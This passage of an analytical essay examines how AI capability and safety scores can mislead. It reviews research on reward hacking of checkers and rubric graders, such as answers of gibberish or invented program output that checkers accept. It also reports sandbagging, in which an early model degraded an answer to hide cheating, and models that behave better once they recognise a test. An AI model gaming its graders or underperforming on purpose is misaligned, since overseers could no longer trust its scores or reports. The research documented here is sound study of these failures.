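The choice of benchmarks can change a model's score by the equivalent of months of progress. Suppose a coding test and a mathematics test both have a difficulty of 155 and *a* = 0.2, and a model scores 50% on coding and 27% on mathematics. Its ability is 155 with coding alone, 150 with mathematics alone, and about 152.6 with both. The five-point gap between the two single-test scores equals more than four months of progress at the current rate.

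Anthropic tried to measure this sensitivity by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of its benchmarks. This shows how the index changes when some of its benchmarks are removed, but it can't show the effect of benchmarks that were never included.

The trend also depends on whose models are included. Epoch's September data can be used to compare Anthropic with the whole industry, with both trend lines starting at Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and a breakpoint in November 2025.

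| Best model from | June 2024 to November 2025 | November 2025 to June 2026 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14.0 points a year | 23.2 points a year | 1.7 |
| Any company | 16.3 points a year | 16.9 points a year | 1.0 |

On these public scores, Anthropic sped up considerably while the frontier as a whole hardly did. Part of Anthropic's bend therefore looks like catching up with competitors, as Todd also suggests, an explanation that would not apply to a company already in the lead. This rough comparison uses single models with wide margins of error and would change with a different break point, but it supports Anthropic's view that the bend didn't come from a feedback loop.

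Todd's other favoured explanation is an unusually large increase in training compute. He also reports outside estimates of about 161 for Mythos Preview on Epoch's scale, within 2 points of Epoch's trend for early April. But a reader pointed out that this number was converted from Anthropic's own figures, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Epoch's April report shows a way to leave less to the analyst's choice. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, scored each by how well it predicted the next six months, and repeated this as more data came in. It also prepared the data in four different ways to see whether the conclusion held. This procedure makes it harder to get a particular answer than choosing a break point does, but it still can't separate AI's contribution from everyone else's.

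### What outside reviewers could check

METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the risk from automated research to be very low. In its original review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The risk report predates Mythos Preview, so the review doesn't assess the slope ratio. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had shared some private results of its monitoring for acceleration.

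METR and Epoch both tested Mythos Preview before its release. METR later examined Mythos 5.1, relying mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran three tests over ten working days. Mythos 5.1 did extremely well on one that rewards faster training of a small language model, and METR considered this result consistent with above-trend progress in some research skills. The model did worse than experts on the other two, which needed more judgement.

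METR tentatively suspected that these skills weren't enough for full automation or drastic acceleration. It also said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any threshold, so nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed the decision the index was meant to inform. The review would be stronger if the reviewer chose the benchmarks and break point before seeing the scores, and chose which researchers to interview.

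### Safety ratings that developers want to raise

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition covers eight companies and uses 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Staff collect public documents and the companies' survey answers, and a panel of independent experts grades each company from A to F in each area. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−.

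The evidence is public, but the experts decide how much each indicator matters, so a reader can't recompute a grade. Much of the evidence concerns what companies have disclosed. If the six areas count equally, a company that improves one of them from D to B by publishing more documents gains a third of a grade overall. Disclosure is partly what the institute wants, so this is hardly cheating, but publishing a policy is much easier than making one that works. There is no documented case of a company publishing empty documents to raise its grade.

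AILuminate, from MLCommons, grades the safety of AI systems by their answers to prompts. Version 1.0 covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons wrote about 24,000 English prompts and keeps half of them secret for the official test. The rest are for practice, and anyone can download a small sample. MLCommons uses a group of AI models to judge whether each answer breaks the rules.

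The grade depends on how the system compares with a reference built from two of the safer small open models. For example, the reference might break the rules in 2% of its answers.

| Grade | Rule | Violations allowed in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | Up to 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | From half to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
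| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

With 12,000 hidden prompts and a true violation rate of 2%, the best of 27 equally safe submissions would gain only about a quarter of a percentage point by luck. But a system that refused every request would break no rules and would earn the top grade, like the agent that passed τ-bench tasks by doing nothing. This is only a possibility, since a useless product would be hard to sell. A separate test of harmless requests would detect such a system.

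A good grade also applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. In a trial MLCommons published in October 2025, the text models' average safety score fell by about 20 percentage points under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A buyer that expects hostile users has a large basis risk if it relies on the ordinary grade.

### Safety scores and general capability

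A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested this by summarising each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks in a single number, then correlating that number with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement.

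On some benchmarks, though, more capable models looked more dangerous. One example is WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons. The link between safety scores and capability therefore varies by benchmark, and each benchmark needs its own check.

One remedy is to compare a model with others of the same capability. Suppose a model's safety score is usually 40 plus half its capability score. A model with a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 78 is then 2 points below what its capability predicts. One with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 72 is 2 points above, although the first model would rank higher on a leaderboard. This adjustment isn't always wanted, because a patient who gets fewer wrong answers benefits even if general capability explains the improvement.

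Ren and colleagues studied models from 2024 and earlier, so their exact correlations may not hold now. In Anthropic's 2026 results, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on capability but did slightly worse in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Two models can't establish a correlation, but they do show that one score can rise without the other.

A better safety score does not always mean less danger either. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model and also as probably its greatest alignment risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people give it more access because it usually behaves well. For instance, if a model misbehaves half as often but does four times the damage each time, the expected harm doubles while the safety score improves.

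### When a model recognises the test

The scores above are reliable only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make a good safety score misleading. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports that when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising tests, some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse. Results on most other evaluations changed little.

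A low capability score can mislead if the model holds back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no cases of this. An early version of Mythos Preview, however, once deliberately made an answer worse after obtaining the exact figure by a forbidden method, reasoning that its answer shouldn't be too accurate. This shows that a model can lower its score on purpose, though the motive here was apparently to hide cheating, not to stay under a safety threshold.

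The absence of detected sandbagging is also weaker evidence for Mythos 5.1 than it would be for an older model, because Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks. A threshold that depends on a low score therefore needs evidence from ordinary use as well as from tests. Comparing the two would reveal a model that does expert research at work but fails the research benchmark.

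## Public indices compared with learned metrics

For much of the scoring in AI training, the developer uses a second model rather than an outside administrator. The resulting score is a learned metric. Public indices and learned metrics are both proxies, but they fail in different ways.

### How a learned metric produces a score

A reward model learns from pairs of answers that people or AI systems have compared. Training adjusts its scores until the preferred answer in each pair usually scores higher, typically with the same curve that Arena uses to rank models. Unlike Arena, which can rank only models that have received votes, a reward model can score an answer that nobody has judged. It does this by relying on features that preferred answers tended to share, some of which have nothing to do with quality.

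An AI judge is a language model instructed to grade an answer, often with a correct answer for comparison. A generative judge writes some reasoning before its verdict, while a discriminative one gives the verdict directly.

A rubric grader is an AI judge that works through a list of weighted criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula

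reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs).

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the likely illness, 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and −2 for suggesting an unsafe dose. An answer that names the illness, doesn't mention a doctor and suggests no dose scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the grader mistakes "take care of yourself" for advice about seeing a doctor, the answer scores 1.

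Models find such mistakes by chance during training because they write so many answers. One set of experiments described below used 256 answers per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in total. A trick that appears once in 10,000 answers would turn up about 13 times even if training never reinforced it, and each success makes the next one more likely.

### The over-optimisation curve

The best-known early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), which compared the learned score used in training with the score from a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. As training optimizes the learned score further, the gold score first rises with it and then falls.

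As an invented example, let *d* be the distance between the trained model and the original, and suppose the reward model's score is 10*d* while true quality is 10*d* − *d*².

| Distance, *d* | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

The best place to stop is at 5, but nothing in the reward model's score marks the spot.

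That work concerned reward models that give a graded score. Many experiments from 2025 and 2026 use verifiers that only accept or reject, with which the decline can be much more sudden.

### Rules and learned checkers in mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a model on mathematics problems with known answers and varied the program that checked its answers. One kind of checker, a rule-based verifier, extracts the final answer and uses hand-written rules to decide whether it equals the correct one. Over 99% of the answers these verifiers accepted were right, but they also rejected about 14% of right answers, for example when an answer said "3 hours" instead of "180 minutes".

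To recover those answers, the researchers built a hybrid that applied the rules first, then used a small language model to recheck anything the rules rejected.

| Checker during training | Best average score on six tests | Did training exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% | No |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf model | 57.3% | No |
| Rules, then a fine-tuned model | 55.6% | Yes, from about step 450 |

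After fine-tuning, the second checker recognised 62% of the right answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right. But around step 450, the training reward jumped while the true score, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The model being trained had learned to submit a single character such as "{", or a long string of gibberish, which the checker accepted. The 55.6% in the table is the run's best score, from before the collapse.

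The off-the-shelf checker may simply have been lucky. In separate tests it accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols, not much better than the fine-tuned version's 29.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover the trick. They had much better results with a discriminative checker, which almost never accepted the fake answers. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. (GPT-4o is a learned metric as well, although it agreed closely with people on 1,000 ordinary answers.)

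A fixed scoring rule can be gamed when it checks only part of what a task asks for. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, describes a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule but checks only the labels the rule produces. Trained models listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

In one experiment, the fixed formulas did worse than the AI judge. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program was small enough to analyse completely, so they could calculate exactly which features of the request had mattered. At the start, the model's explanations scored 0.731 on this true measure.

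| Reward during training | Final score under that reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measure | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Formula: are the cited features enough to explain the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Formula: does the answer cite the features that mattered? | 0.974 | 0.692 |

Neither formula penalised irrelevant features, so the models padded their explanations. One explanation cited eight features when only three had determined the outcome. An AI judge did no harm in the same set-up. The loss under the first formula recurred in all ten repeat runs, though its size varied widely. The models were small and the task was unusual, but the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that formulas are safe and judges are not.

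### Weak and strong rubric graders

Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions with two graders. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading AI models on 76% to 83% of criteria, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on about 92%. At regular intervals they took the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

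| Grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, most of what the model was learning to get credit for was wrong. This was consistent with its results on HealthBench, an outside test, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model's score was still improving when training ended.

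Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common was accepting an answer that met only one of two requirements, such as one that gave a dose without the required warning.

Gupta and Joshi report that even after a model was trained with the strong grader, judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model covered more of the points listed in the rubric but was less accurate and less concise. This is basis risk in the rubric itself, which a perfect grader would not remove because it would apply the same rubric.

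### Why one consistent mistake can ruin training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In some runs the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report the final pass rates.

| Planted error | True pass rate after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
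| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic. But the models learned to use the word "python" by writing a short program and making up its output, because they couldn't run it. The checker accepted the made-up number every time. Once every answer contains the trick, every answer earns the same reward, so the algorithm has no differences to learn from and nothing moves the model back towards correct arithmetic.

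Gupta and Joshi also report that training didn't exploit an error that occurred only half the time, because it gave too little advantage over other answers. The arithmetic makes this plausible. The models could solve about 20% of the sums at the start. A trick that always works gets a reward of 1, which is more than the model would average by solving the sums at any success rate below 100%. A trick that works half the time averages 0.5, so it is better at first but worse once the model solves more than half the sums. If the trick is rare to begin with, the model may reach that point before the trick becomes common. On a task where the model never solves more than 30% of the problems, the half-reliable trick would remain better.

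Egashira and colleagues use a quantity they call conditional advantage to predict which errors do the most damage. For a pattern *t* it is

*C*(*t*) = the average of *A*\*(*y*) over all answers *y* that contain *t*,

where *A*\*(*y*) is how far an answer's true reward lies above or below that of the model's other attempts at the same question, divided by the standard deviation. If answers with the pattern are common and worse than average, rewarding them leads to collapse. If they are better than average, training usually stalls at a mediocre level. A pattern that is both rare and harmful tends to die out.

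The checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to how well the trained models will do. In one run, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side, and training stalled. When the researchers halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse.

Random errors are much less dangerous. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones at random, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. A different model collapsed at 30%, so not every model tolerates this much noise.

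Wrongly rejecting good answers also tends to slow training without ruining it. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject everything written in English, one model learned to do its math in Chinese.

The distinction between random noise and exploitable error also applies to published indices. Noise in a thermometer's readings mostly slows learning, whereas anyone could repeatedly exploit the error created by the fixed minimum in Chainlink's LUNA price.

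### Does training create the exploit or only amplify it?

Some researchers think a model learns most of its tricks for gaming a checker in earlier training. Others think that training on a flawed checker makes these tricks far more common or teaches the model new ones.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, set out the theory behind the first view. If the developer penalises KL divergence from the original model, the ideal result of training gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

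(original probability of *y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β),

where *r* is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise, and β is the strength of the penalty. Every accepted answer gets the same boost, so their proportions stay fixed. Suppose a model originally gives the right answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and rejected answers otherwise. If training removes the rejected ones, the shares become 75% and 25%. Someone who counts all answers will say that cheating has risen from 10% to 25%. Someone who counts only accepted answers will say that it was 25% all along.

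This theory can't explain the "python" run, in which correct answers almost disappeared even though the checker accepted them too. Real training changes parameters that all questions share, and Li and colleagues tested the effect of this sharing by training a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong number for each problem. The researchers kept the error rate constant and varied how many problems had the same wrong number.

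Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when each problem accepted a different wrong number, and 16.0% when all 64 accepted the same one. Training on a problem that accepts a wrong number makes the model more likely to give that number on every problem, and problems that reject it counteract this. The pattern disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

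The 16.0% average is unreliable because the ten runs varied widely, and their median was only 11%, below the starting level. With a higher learning rate, cheating on the shared number rose in all ten runs. The experiment therefore partly supports both sides, and the outcome depends on the checker's errors and the training settings. Two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart, so the errors worth fixing first are those that can be exploited on many questions.

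The word "create" may be too strong, because the algorithm can reinforce only answers that the model has produced at least once. But most checks of the original model would miss a trick that appears once in 100,000 answers, and if that trick later came to dominate the model's answers, it would look entirely new.

### The unhackability theorem

Could a developer choose a proxy that is safe however hard training pushes on it? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is nearly impossible. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

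*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In other words, moving from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room equally. The proxy gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy is unhackable, because switching to a plan with a higher proxy score never leaves fewer rooms clean. The example then allows the robot to act at random.

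| Plan | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic, never the other rooms | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clean the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen always | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy prefers the first plan and the owner prefers the second, so the same proxy has become hackable.

The theorem applies when the available policies include all small variations around at least one of them. Any unhackable pair of rewards must then either rank every policy identically or include a reward that gives every policy the same score. This is because *J* is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If two such sums never rank two of these policies in opposite orders, they must produce the same ranking, unless one sum is constant. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

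The proof assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It also requires that continuous range of policies. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this finite-list result, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. The result for a continuous range is more relevant to language models, because training can adjust their word probabilities by tiny amounts.

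The proof does not depend on where the reward comes from. A rainfall formula and a neural network both turn a situation into a number, and the theorem applies to either one if it meets the theorem's conditions. An index that depends on past values meets them only if the description of the situation includes those values.

A proxy counts as hackable even if the only harmful change is one that training would never produce, so the theorem doesn't imply that hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition that covers both learned and hand-written rewards. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the policy the developer started with.

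In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an agent that divides a limited budget among several aims, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent gives each uncovered aim a weight of (1 − λ) times its true value, where λ is how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. Suppose two aims are equally valuable, only one is measured, at its true value, and λ is 0.8. The weights are then 1 and 0.2. If results grow with the square root of effort, the agent puts about 96% of its effort into the measured aim. The same analysis applies to reward models, human ratings and rule-based checks. Its key assumption, that some aims go unmeasured, is hard to dispute.

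### The two kinds of metric side by side

| | External index | Learned metric |
|---|---|---|
| Who can alter the score | The administrator, contributors, and anyone who can reach an instrument or trade in the market | The developer, and the model in training through what it writes |
| What an attempt costs | Often money, physical access or legal risk, but very little if the tasks and scorer are public | One more answer |
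| How people find errors | Comparison with other data, complaints from users who lose money, outside audits | Human labels, stronger judges, deliberate attacks |
| Coverage of the aim | Usually narrow, with gaps that a reader can often see in the formula | Usually broader, with gaps that are hard to see |
| Drift | The administrator changes the formula or the data, or stops publishing | The developer can freeze the metric, but it meets new kinds of answer as training goes on |
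| Public checking | Possible if the method and data are public | Rarely possible unless the developer releases the metric |
| Outside stakes | Other people's payments and decisions depend on the number | Usually none beyond the developer and its users |

The biggest difference is how difficult and risky it is to try gaming the measure. Whoever tampered with the Paris temperature sensor had to get to it and risked prison, whereas a model that writes "{" instead of an answer risks one low reward and gets thousands of tries. An external index loses this protection once the model can reach its data, as with a public benchmark whose scorer runs in the same environment as the agent.

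Some people with a stake in a public index have a reason to falsify it, while others have a reason to watch it. Outsiders can't bet on a laboratory's private reward model, so they lack that reason to falsify it, but they also don't monitor it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that if a checker accepts every right answer, a developer can't tell from its feedback alone whether it also accepts wrong ones. Even a complete training record of prompts, answers and verdicts would look the same either way, so someone has to check some accepted answers by other means. The same logic applies to an index, since one can't tell from a rainfall series how many crops failed.

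Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign for rubric graders that takes fewer resources. They compared how likely the model was to write certain answers with and without the rubric in view. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and with the weak grader it stopped narrowing at about the point where real progress stopped. The evidence comes from one research team and one type of training.

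Drift in a learned metric is easy to overlook because the metric itself may not have changed. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If a model improved that much during training, a developer who had tested the checker only beforehand would greatly overestimate how many wrong answers it rejected by the end.

None of these studies trains one copy of a model on an external index and another on a learned metric for the same aim, then compares the damage. The mathematics experiment comes closest, but its rule-based checker belonged to the developer and had no administrator who could revise it and no contributors with money at stake. The case for preferring one kind of metric therefore rests on separate evidence about each. Researchers could run a direct test by training one copy of a forecasting model on resolved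 outcomes and another on an AI judge's opinion of its reasoning, then comparing how well both forecast later events.

### Public scores that a model computes

Some scores, such as those from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and Perspective API, are both public indices and learned metrics. Like other public indices, they matter outside model development, because companies advertise them. Each attempt to game them takes as little effort as an attempt on any other learned metric.

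A public index can also fail as a check on private training. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained against a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The models learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge meant to measure their true quality, and they reached an 89.6% win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard's second version. A developer who saw the private and public scores rise together might have concluded that the models had improved. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, since one study found that nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two.

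### Combining them

How a developer combines two checkers matters as much as which checkers they choose. Suppose a rule-based program accepts 86% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, a learned checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent.

| Accept an answer if | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Either checker accepts it | 98.6% | 30.7% |
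| Both checkers accept it | 77.4% | 0.3% |

The hybrid in the mathematics study used the first rule, so any answer that fooled the learned checker passed, even if the rule-based checker had rejected it. Under the second rule, "{" would have earned no reward. The second rule wrongly rejects more answers, but the evidence above suggests that this usually does less harm in training than wrongly accepting them.

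With graded scores, averaging has a similar weakness. If an answer scores 0.6 both on an index and with a judge, a trick that lowers the index score to 0.4 and raises the judge's score to 1 lifts the average from 0.6 to 0.7. Taking the lower of the two scores would cut the reward to 0.4. This protects against tricks that raise only one score, but not against those that raise both.

Most external indices can't score individual answers because they appear monthly or describe a whole market, so they are more useful as an occasional check. Egashira and colleagues alternated a flawed checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker at one step in ten rescued most runs that would have stalled. Runs heading for collapse needed it at every second step, and even then the models mostly kept the trick that fooled the flawed checker and did correct work alongside it. In another study that Gupta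 and Joshi cite, getting correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random.

Moya and colleagues use the labels from such checks to correct training directly. In their experiments, which included a language model, checking only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and raised the share of correct answers.

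These checks all used the truth, or something very close to it, so an index with serious basis risk would be a weaker guide. The index would also no longer be an independent check if the developer used it to choose among saved versions of the model, because the chosen version's score would partly reflect luck, as on a leaderboard.
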